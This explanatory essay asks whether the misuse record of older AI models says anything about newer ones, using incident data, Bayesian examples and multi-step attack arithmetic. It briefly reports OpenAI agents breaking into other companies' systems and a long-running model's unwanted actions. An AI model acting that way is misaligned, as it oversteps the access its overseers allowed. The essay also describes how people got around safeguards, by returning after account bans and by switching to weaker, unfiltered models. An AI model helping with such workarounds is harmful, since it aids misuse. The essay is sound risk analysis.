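# Does the Misuse Record of Older AI Models Tell Us About Newer Ones?

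## Misuse records, uplift and model generations

General-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Developers have since replaced their models with clearly more capable ones several times. People have used these models to run scams, break into computer systems and plan violent crimes, and companies, journalists and courts have documented many cases. There is no publicly known case of a person using an AI model to bring about a mass-casualty attack.

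Whether the misuse record of older AI models should reassure us about the next one depends on what people have observed, over how much use, and how closely the observed models resemble new ones. This is a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous.

### Basic terms

Misuse is the use of an AI model by a person who intends to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes misuse from malfunctions, in which a system fails without anyone intending it to. In one clear case, a US court sentenced a 23-year-old Nebraska man to 121 months in prison for an armed bank robbery that he had planned with ChatGPT (Agbo, 2026, *23-year-old man jailed 121 months for bank robbery planned with ChatGPT*). Other cases are less clear because intent is hard to see from outside. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic,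 which develops the Claude models, described five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could support biological weapons, but said it was not asserting that any of them meant harm.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above what it would be with the tools they already had, such as a search engine and a textbook. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses it as a ratio: the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without. If a beginner would succeed once in a thousand tries alone and five times in a thousand with a model, the ratio is 5. An expert who goes from 40 to 60 per cent has a ratio of only 1.5, although the model raised the expert's chance by 20 percentage points and the beginner's by 0.4. An uplift figure therefore means little without knowing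 the baseline and who the person is. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it. In one of its cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on avian influenza, and the company judged the uplift to be limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping attackers, such as refusals, filters on requests and answers, account checks and restricted access. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The company banned the associated accounts, but the operator of the platform behind them was back within days. Even this partial control depends on a company running the model. Anyone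 can download and run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and its developer cannot then monitor its use or withdraw it.

A model generation is a set of models with similar capabilities. A new generation begins when developers release clearly more capable models. Anthropic makes such a distinction in biology. It believes its tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company no longer gives that assurance for its current models, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards. People still use older generations after new ones are released, so a misuse case from 2026 is not necessarily evidence about that year's best models. The avian influenza researcher, whose work Anthropic discovered in May 2026, was using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to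 the company's weakest class of models, because filters blocked such work on the stronger ones.

Exposure is the amount of use a misuse record covers, measured in users, months or attempts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Bengio and colleagues report that ChatGPT grew from 200 million to 700 million weekly users in about a year. If the number of scams run with ChatGPT had also grown three and a half times, the number of scams per user would have stayed the same.

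The unit used to measure exposure also matters. Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a failure rate per task and a failure rate per hour of operation are not interchangeable. The same holds for misuse rates. The most informative unit would be attempts by people who mean harm, but no public source counts those. Another hundred million people asking for recipes would increase exposure as measured by users but add almost no opportunities for an attack.

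### What a misuse record contains

A misuse record is everything observed about the misuse of a deployed model, including the absence of serious harm. The most detailed part comes from the companies that run the models, since they can often examine the conversations. Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyberattacks and fraud to conventional weapons. Such reports also include failed attempts. For example, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, test-fired one, and within hours asked Claude to work out why the test had failed.

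Such reports are selective, though. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. A company can also report only what it detects, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists investment in detection as a source of bias in company figures, along with reporting criteria that shift over time. A jump in the number of banned accounts may reflect more misuse or better detection. When people run open-weight models on their own machines, no company can report on how they use them.

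Incident databases cover more events, but less precisely. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges that database with two others, one of them run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and counts 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Only some of these incidents involve misuse. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a version of the data that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains. That version had 1,498 incidents in June 2026, of which 567, or about 38 per cent, fell under malicious actors.

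Such counts can't be read as rates because, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, a raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Entries also differ in how many instances they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it (a malfunction, not misuse, but the counting problem is the same). They found twelve full matches for 2025, which they estimated stood for between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Aviation has a similar problem. As *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes, NASA states that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot yield a total frequency or a stable trend.

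Police and court cases are far fewer, but a conviction settles facts that a news story leaves open. In August 2026 a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida received eight years of probation after OpenAI had reported his ChatGPT conversations about his ex-girlfriend to the FBI, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026). CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* lists the charges in his plea deal, which concern threats, cyberstalking and the use of a communication device. The names of the charges don't mention AI, so a search of crime statistics would probably miss the case. An arrest establishes less than a conviction. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* discusses a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack. The police allege that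 he used AI in the potential planning, but the details remain undisclosed, including how much the AI helped.

### Frequent misuse and catastrophic misuse

The rest of the record is the absence of an attack that kills thousands. Bank robbery, fraud and stalking are minor only compared with such an attack, but they happen often enough to count. In an earlier snapshot of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents under malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. These counts are biased, but they are large enough for an analyst to compare periods or methods of attack and notice changes.

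No catastrophic misuse of AI has been recorded, so Bengio and colleagues separate harms that AI systems already cause from risks that "have not yet materialised". There may be no cases because the models offered too little help to matter, because safeguards stopped the people who tried, or because hardly anyone tried. These explanations have different implications for a more capable model, and the lack of cases alone doesn't show which of them apply.

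Mengesha and colleagues also warn against treating missing data as an absence of harm. This warning matters less for completed mass-casualty attacks, which would be hard to overlook, than for abandoned attempts, preparations still under way, and a model's role in an attack whose planner never mentioned using it.

### The coin that someone swaps

Statisticians call a process stationary when its underlying rates do not change over the period observed. Repeated tosses of a coin are the standard example. Suppose the coin is bent and its chance of landing tails is unknown. If it lands tails 9 times in 900 tosses, a reasonable estimate of that chance is 1 per cent, and more tosses will make the estimate more precise. Tosses from Monday and Friday count equally because the same coin produced them.

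Now suppose someone swaps the coin for another after those 900 tosses, and the next 100 tosses give 10 tails. The combined total is 19 tails in 1,000 tosses, or 1.9 per cent. That is too high for the old coin, whose rate was about 1 per cent, and far too low for the new one, whose rate looks closer to 10 per cent. Someone who relied on the combined rate would expect about two tails in the next 100 tosses and would probably see around ten.

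The algebra shows where the assumption enters. If one coin has a chance $p$ of tails, the probability of any particular sequence with $k$ tails in $n$ tosses is

$$p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Only the totals $k$ and $n$ appear, so nothing is lost by adding the tosses up. With two coins, whose chances are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability is

$$p_1^{k_1}(1-p_1)^{n_1-k_1}\; p_2^{k_2}(1-p_2)^{n_2-k_2}.$$

This reduces to the first formula, with $k=k_1+k_2$ and $n=n_1+n_2$, when $p_1=p_2$. Anyone who adds up the two sets of tosses and treats the sum as the record of one coin is assuming that $p_1=p_2$, either because the coin was never swapped or because the swap made no difference.

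A newly released model is most like a coin swapped in after the last recorded toss. The record then holds 900 tosses of the old coin and none of the new. The estimate of 1 per cent has a fairly small margin of error, but that margin applies only to the old coin's rate. Another 9,000 tosses of the old coin would narrow it without making the estimate any more relevant to the new one. The new coin could land tails more often, or it could land tails less often, as a new model with better safeguards might. If both coins are known to come from the same mint, the first coin's record is some evidence about the second, and there are statistical methods for giving such evidence partial weight.

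Zhao makes the same comparison between coin tosses and AI services, but about ordinary failures rather than attacks, and observes that even inference about a coin "assumes a stable mechanism". For an AI service, the mechanism includes the model's parameters, its standing instructions, its filters and the routing of requests between models. A change in any of these can make earlier evidence less relevant, and providers announce only some changes. The misuse record also contains the least evidence about the newest models. Apart from one case of distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, Anthropic's 2026 report contains no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, the most capable it covers. Strong safeguards may explain this, as may the fact that those models were on general release for only part of the period.

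*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes existing models, which testers can examine directly, from future models, whose capabilities they can only infer. A newly released model is in the first group, so testers can examine its capabilities directly. But it has no misuse record yet, so any claim about how people will misuse it is an inference from older models.

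Even when a rate never changes, it is hard to tell from zero observed events how low it must be. Replacing one model generation with another raises two more questions. Can the records of several generations be pooled as if they came from one process? And how quickly does an old record stop being relevant as models, safeguards and users change?

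## The argument that a quiet record does not carry over

The swapped coin is a reason to distrust a combined total, but the old tosses might still contain some hint about the new coin. A stronger argument holds that, for catastrophic misuse, the record of older models contains almost no hint about a more capable one. It has four premises:

1. The misuse record comes from models that are less capable than the new one.
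2. The expected harm from misuse depends on how capable the model is.
3. Expected harm may rise steeply somewhere between the capability of the old models and that of the new one.
4. A quiet past is about equally likely whether or not such a rise lies ahead.

If all four hold, nobody can tell from the record alone whether the new model lies beyond a steep rise. A record is "quiet" here if it contains no catastrophic misuse, even if it is full of fraud and computer break-ins.

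Premise 1 follows from what a new model generation is. Premise 2 should be qualified with "other things being equal", because harm also depends on safeguards, how many people try to cause it, and materials and skills that no model supplies. Premise 3 is only that expected harm *may* rise steeply. This could happen, for example, if an attack fails unless each of several steps succeeds, because small improvements at every step would multiply. A capability threshold is the level of capability beyond which expected harm rises steeply.

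Premise 4 is the least obvious, but two hypothetical worlds illustrate it. In one, expected harm stays low at the new model's level of capability. In the other, it rises sharply once capability passes that of the old models. The worlds differ only at this higher level, which nobody has used yet. People in both have used the same old models, which gave attackers the same modest help, so both worlds probably have the same quiet record.

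Safety engineers face a similar problem when they update a self-driving car's software or move the car to another city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) stresses that a record of safe operation belongs to the conditions in which engineers collected it, and that its relevance becomes uncertain once those conditions change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how far fatality-free miles driven by version A of a car support a claim about version B, given some probability that B is at least as safe as A. If that probability is 1, A's miles also count as evidence about B. If it is 0.8, they support much less. In that case, to claim conservatively and with 95 per cent confidence that B is 100 times safer than human drivers, engineers would need B to drive 69 million miles without a fatality, even though A had already driven 69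 million.

Even 0.8 would be hard to justify for a new AI model without further evidence, because developers build it to be more capable than the last. Better safeguards might make up for the extra capability, but someone would have to show that they do.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst considers three hypotheses about where a capability threshold lies. Before looking at the record, the analyst gives a 60 per cent probability that there is no threshold at or below the new model's level, 20 per cent that there is one between the old models and the new one, and 20 per cent that the old models have already passed it.

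The analyst then asks how likely a quiet record would be under each hypothesis. If the old models are below any threshold, a quiet record is very likely, say 0.95. (It is not certain, because someone might carry out an attack with little help from a model.) If the old models are already past a threshold, a quiet record would be surprising, say 0.10. Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers:

$$P(H\mid \text{quiet})=\frac{P(H)\,P(\text{quiet}\mid H)}{\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(\text{quiet}\mid H_i)}$$

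Each hypothesis's updated probability is its starting probability times the chance of a quiet record under it, divided by the sum of the three products, which here is 0.78.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a quiet record | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold up to the new model's level | 60% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 73% |
| Threshold between the old models and the new one | 20% | 0.95 | 0.19 | 24% |
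| Old models already past a threshold | 20% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3% |

The new model is past a threshold if the threshold lies just ahead of the old models or if the old models had already passed it. The probability of that falls from 40 to 27 per cent, so the quiet record is somewhat reassuring. All of the reassurance comes from nearly ruling out that the old models had already passed a threshold. The probability that a threshold lies just ahead rises slightly, from 20 to 24 per cent. It rises only because the probability removed from the nearly eliminated hypothesis is divided between the other two in proportion to their starting probabilities, so the increase doesn't make the quiet record a warning sign.

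The analyst began by considering "no threshold" three times as likely as "threshold just ahead", and no number of quiet years with the old models would change that ratio. Even if those years reduced the probability that the old models had passed a threshold to zero, the analyst would end at 75 per cent for no threshold and 25 per cent for one just ahead. The old record therefore can't bring the new model's figure below 25 per cent, a floor set by the analyst's starting probabilities. Someone who began with 75 per cent for no threshold and 5 per cent for one just ahead would end at about 6 per cent for one just ahead, and the old record can't settle the two analysts' disagreement about the new model.

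The result also depends on the 0.10, which reflects an assumption that someone would probably have used the old models for an attack if they had been dangerous enough. But a record can also be quiet because few people tried or because safeguards stopped them. An analyst who takes those explanations seriously might raise the 0.10 to 0.50, and the new model's probability of being past a threshold would then be 34 per cent, slightly below the original 40.

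The record roughly rules out the idea that older models, as companies deployed them and people used them, made catastrophe likely. It counts against the claim that those models would soon lead to a mass-casualty attack, and it supports releasing another model of about the same capability under the same safeguards. It provides much less evidence about a model that can do things the older ones could not.

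### Learning about the next model from the current one

OpenAI made the best-known case for the opposite view in early 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The document contrasts two pictures of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In a "discontinuous world", AI jumps at some moment from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers can prepare for that moment only by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. In a "continuous world", AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI believes that we live in the continuous world, so it practises iterative deployment, which means releasing models one after another, studying how people use and misuse them, and improving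 its safeguards as it goes.

This is a serious challenge to premise 4. If capability grows in small steps, a dangerous ability should first appear in a weak and unreliable form. Some people would try to use it and fail. Developers would see partly successful attempts in their logs, and police would uncover plots in which a model had helped a little. The record just before a steep rise would therefore differ from one with no rise ahead.

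In the worked example, someone who accepts this would lower the chance of a quiet record from 0.95 to perhaps 0.50 for the case where a threshold lies just ahead. The probability of that case would then fall from 20 to about 14 per cent instead of rising to 24, and the new model's total probability of being past a threshold would fall to 17 per cent.

But that calculation needs a stricter meaning of "quiet". To get the extra reassurance, an analyst has to see no catastrophe and also look for early signs of danger and find none. The actual record doesn't meet that standard, because it includes the Yemeni rocket project and the ambiguous biology cases that Anthropic described. Someone who believes that danger emerges gradually has to treat such cases as possible early signs.

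Other reasons to favour iterative deployment are that people use a released model in ways its developer didn't think to test, and that society gets time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the strategy again in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. He called those incidents lessons and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese news story based on New York Times reporting.

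Holding models back also has drawbacks. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse among the ways AI could go very badly, but also warns that restricting advanced AI to a few people concentrates power. It calls for restrictions that address "specific measurable risks" and opposes broad ones based on hypothetical risks. It is fair to hold the four-premise argument to that standard. The argument applies equally to every new generation of models, so it can't show by itself that any particular model is dangerous. It shows only that the evidence must come from something other than the old record, such as tests of the new model.

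OpenAI calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. OpenAI is warning there against assuming that future models will behave well by default, but the point also applies to misuse. The company also accepts that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even given its benefits, in which case it might give access only to trusted users.

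OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets capability thresholds. The company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at a "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. These thresholds require OpenAI to check what a new model can do, even if little misuse of the last one was recorded. They don't imply a sudden rise in harm, because a threshold can be set even where capability rises smoothly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

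The main disagreement is therefore about how much each model differs from the last. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. Trager was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but expects "phase changes" between models, after which old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. Mowshowitz adds that developers who wait to observe the effects of exponential growth before responding will respond too late. On this view, iterative deployment is a good policy only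 if developers also use it to decide when to stop.

In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that its existing tests had missed, and that it paused access and improved its tests and safeguards before resuming. OpenAI counts this in favour of iterative deployment, and with some reason: it found the failures through use, on a small scale, while it could still switch the model off. A critic can answer that OpenAI's experience with earlier models had not prepared it for this one, which is what premise 4 would lead one to expect. Both readings are sound. They also suggest a condition: a developer learns safely from deployment when it can limit access, watch closely and withdraw the model, which it mostly can't do with an open-weight model. (The failures in this case were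 unwanted actions by the model, not misuse, so they bear on the method more than on the misuse record.)

### The dispute over GPT-2

The two sides also disagree about the release of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Many machine-learning researchers saw the decision as a bid for publicity and a blow to scientific openness, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the caution. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full model, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language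 Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early attempt to learn about a larger model from a smaller one. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the full model. By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it also had a direct comparison of the versions from researchers at Cornell University, who had asked people to rate the credibility of text from each. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. It also thought that misuse would become more likely if the output of such models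 became more reliable and coherent, and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

Six years later, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the outsized caution suited to a world where AGI arrives suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, called this rewriting history. Brundage argued that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. None of the caution, Brundage said, came from a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage conceded that releasing everything at once would probably have turned out fine, but said it would still not have been a responsible choice given what people knew at the time.

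OpenAI's statements from 2019 support Brundage. A plan to release a larger model unless people misuse the smaller one is effectively iterative deployment, and it does not require a belief in sudden jumps.

Brundage's other criticism matters more for the misuse record. Nolan reports that Brundage feared OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern, and otherwise "just keep shipping". Under such a rule, a quiet record always counts in favour of release. If premise 4 is right, the record counts just as strongly in favour of release when the next model is dangerous.

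### Past false alarms

GPT-2 is also the standard example in a broader argument that new warnings about AI models deserve little belief, because people have called models too dangerous before and the feared harm did not arrive. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose has described this as a "crying wolf" problem for AI safety advocates. People discount their warnings because companies keep releasing models and no catastrophe follows.

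The argument returned in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic later added safeguards and put the model on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, compared the episode to the one with GPT-2 and accused Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle".

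In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram describes the suspicion behind such charges, which is that a company may win customers and persuade governments to give it a say in regulation by making its models sound dangerous.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it concerns the warnings, not the models. Someone who decides that Anthropic's warnings carry no information should return to the estimate they would have made without them, which is 27 per cent in the worked example. Marcus doesn't conclude that the models are safe either, and in 2025 told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was an excuse to put products into the real world without first testing them properly in isolation.

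People can also mistake a precaution for a failed prediction. If a developer delays a model because it correctly estimates a 10 per cent chance of serious harm, then nine times out of ten an immediate release would have led to no serious harm. One uneventful release is therefore weak evidence that the developer was wrong, though a long run of them would be better evidence if the warnings concerned similar harms and the developers then released the models without the precautions. GPT-2 and Mythos don't form such a run. OpenAI worried about deceptive text rather than mass casualties, and Anthropic added safeguards before general release, so a quiet period afterwards can't show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

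Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, makes a better argument, because it concerns the size of the step. Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6 per cent, which Newport sees as solid incremental progress, not a leap. But the two models differed far more on another of Anthropic's tests. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. This test deserves more weight because it is closer to the harm. The developer Simon Willison, whom the article quotes, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but expected that the caution was warranted this time.

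The false-alarm argument now bears only on how often thresholds occur. Developers have replaced their models several times, and no replacement has led to a mass-casualty attack. Suppose there have been five replacements, and that an attack would have followed if any of them had crossed a threshold. If each had a 50 per cent chance of crossing one, five replacements without an attack would happen only about 3 per cent of the time ($0.5^5$). If the chance was 20 per cent, as in the worked example, it would happen about 33 per cent of the time ($0.8^5$). The history is therefore strong evidence against very frequent thresholds, but only weak evidence against a 20 per cent chance.

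Even this modest inference depends on the next change resembling the earlier ones. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has given a reason to doubt this. It announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to meet its Critical threshold, which means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By that assessment, the records of OpenAI's earlier models all come from below the threshold.

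## Why harm can rise steeply while capability rises smoothly

Expected harm can rise steeply, as premise 3 allows, even while models' abilities improve steadily, because harm depends on whether whole attacks succeed. The chance of success can go from negligible to substantial when an attack needs many steps to go right, when one difficult step holds up all the others, or when the attack takes more skill than almost anyone has.

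### Attacks with many steps

If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^{20}$. That is about 1 per cent when each step is 80 per cent reliable, 12 per cent at 90, 36 per cent at 95 and 82 per cent at 99. Raising each step's reliability from 80 to 99 per cent, an increase of less than a quarter, makes overall success about 70 times as likely.

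Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to ask how long a task a model can complete. If $H_s$ is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run has fallen to $s$, then

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 90 per cent accuracy per step has an even chance ($s=0.5$) of completing a task of about 7 steps. A model with 99 per cent accuracy has the same chance at about 69 steps, and one with 99.9 per cent at about 693. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent would raise the score on a benchmark of single steps by less than one percentage point.

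Attackers don't have to get every step right the first time, though. If they can repeat each failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, so a step with reliability $p$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. A reliability of 80 per cent becomes 96 per cent, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1 per cent to 44 per cent.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps, no retries | 20 steps, one retry per step |
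|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 3% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 15% |
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

With retries, going from 80 to 99 per cent reliability only slightly more than doubles the chance of success. The steep rise now comes earlier, between 60 and 80 per cent reliability, where the chance of success goes from 3 to 44 per cent. Someone who forgot about retries would therefore expect the dangerous model to arrive later than it would.

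A second try helps only if the person notices the failure and is able to start the step again. AI agents do better when they can take more actions. In *Odysseys* (2026), a collection of long tasks on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5 per cent of the tasks perfectly when it could take 100 actions and 76.5 per cent when it could take 200. People tend to give up sooner. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates, from past plots and a survey of forecasters, that about 32 per cent of lone attackers who spend a month trying to make a biological weapon would keep going for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. A model that shortened each try would give such people more tries before they gave up.

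The formula also assumes that the steps are independent and equally reliable, so multiplying the reliability of single steps can give a figure that is far too high or too low. Long tasks are still harder for AI agents. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, GPT-5 completed 44 per cent of the tasks that took up to five steps and 14 per cent of those that took more than ten.

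In *Where to Look* (2026), a model had to move through a scene to a target viewpoint, and it chose the same action as an expert 72 per cent of the time. If it had to match the expert at each of about 30 decisions, and each match were independent, it would succeed roughly once in 18,000 attempts. It succeeded in 9.4 per cent of attempts, presumably in part because an action that differs from the expert's can still lead to the target. *h1* (2025) found the opposite with chains of school maths problems, where a model did worse than independence would predict. It solved more than 80 per cent of single problems, which would imply at least 40 per cent of chains of four, but it solved only 6.7 per cent.

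Sinha and colleagues found one cause of such shortfalls. They gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, and asked them only to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but their accuracy fell as the task went on, and fell further when the researchers planted mistakes earlier in the conversation. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, its reasoning version, could both do a single step, but when asked for many steps in one reply, V3 failed at as few as four, while R1 managed more than 100.

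How steeply harm rises also depends on how much attackers differ in reliability. Suppose they average 80 per cent reliability at each step, but half are 99 per cent reliable and the other half 61 per cent. About 41 per cent of the whole group would complete 20 steps, nearly all of them from the skilled half. If every attacker were 80 per cent reliable, only about 1 per cent would ($0.8^{20}$). Righetti similarly points out that a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably better than average, and so has a higher chance of succeeding at the eleventh. The more attackers differ in this way, the more of the danger exists before any model helps them, and the less steeply it rises afterwards.

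### One step that holds up the others

Suppose an attack has five steps. Nobody can do one of them, and each of the other four works half the time, so the attack never succeeds. Better models raise the success rate of those four steps to 90 per cent, but the attack still never succeeds. Then a new model makes the missing step work 90 per cent of the time, and the attack's chance of success rises from zero to 59 per cent. If that model had arrived while the other four steps were still at 50 per cent, the chance would have risen to only about 6 per cent. The earlier progress made the jump much larger, even though it hadn't changed the number of successful attacks.

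This mechanism would make a quiet record least informative, so it matters whether such steps exist. The biology experts Righetti interviewed mostly doubted that they do. Many said that no single technical step blocks every attempt at epidemic terrorism, and that removing any one obstacle would not make success certain. They compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. On that picture, removing one obstacle raises the risk but does not take it from zero to high.

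An attacker may also be able to go round a difficult step. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model an attack as a chain in which some stages offer several routes. If the routes are independent and route $r$ works with probability $p_r$, the stage succeeds with probability

$$1-\prod_r(1-p_r).$$

Three independent routes that each work 30 per cent of the time give the stage a 66 per cent chance of success. A stage with several routes is less likely to block the whole attack, and solving one more route adds less to the chance of success.

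A limiting step can also keep harm low even after a model becomes very capable. Anterola and colleagues point out that language models mainly supply information, whereas some stages of a biological attack are physical. If the physical stages together succeeded 2 per cent of the time, perfect information could not raise overall success above 2 per cent. The limit is milder in Righetti's calculations. Raising only the share of science graduates who could make a virus, from 1 to 10 per cent, increased expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to less than 10,000, because the other obstacles remained.

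Tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and struggle to write down, is often proposed as the limiting step in biology. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute its importance. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His success shows that the obstacle can be overcome, but it doesn't show how many people with the same instructions would fail, and a case from chemistry may not apply to virology.

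If hands-on skill is the limiting step, we would expect little misuse of models that got better only at explaining, and that record is weak evidence about a model that could teach the skill. If Brent and McKelvey are right instead, the low level of misuse needs another explanation, such as safeguards or few people trying.

### Skills that almost nobody has

A model can also matter by bringing more people up to the level an attack requires. Suppose that the relevant skill follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the attack takes a skill 4 standard deviations above the mean. About 32 people in a million have it. If a model adds $u$ standard deviations to everyone's skill, it multiplies the number of capable people by

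$$\frac{1-\Phi(4-u)}{1-\Phi(4)},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of people whose skill lies below $x$. An uplift of 0.5 raises the number to about 233 in a million, or 7 times as many. An uplift of 1 raises it to about 1,350, or 43 times as many. The first half-step adds about 200 capable people per million and the second, which is equally large, adds more than 1,100.

These multiples depend on the far tail of the curve, which nobody has measured for skills of this kind. The logistic distribution is similar to the normal one near the middle but has more people at the extremes. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives multiples of about 2.5 and 6 instead of 7 and 43. The multiples are also smaller for easier attacks. If an attack requires skill 2 standard deviations above the mean, an uplift of 0.5 roughly triples the number of capable people. The example also assumes the same uplift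 for everyone, but novices may be unable to use advanced advice, and specialists may not need basic advice.

Righetti divides people into groups instead of using a bell curve, and estimates that about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates and 20 million people with science or engineering degrees could afford the equipment. About 20 per cent of the biologists and 1 per cent of the graduates could make a known virus. If both rates rose by ten percentage points, about 2 million more graduates could make one, compared with 15,000 more biologists, because the graduates outnumber the biologists by more than 100 to 1. Unlike the bell curve, the group sizes are rough counts of actual populations, but the success rates are still guesses, and very few people in either group would want to use the ability.

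### Jumps in capability and jumps in harm

None of these mechanisms involves a jump in capability. Whether capability itself jumps is a separate question, which AI researchers have debated since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). That paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks among the examples. Models performed no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

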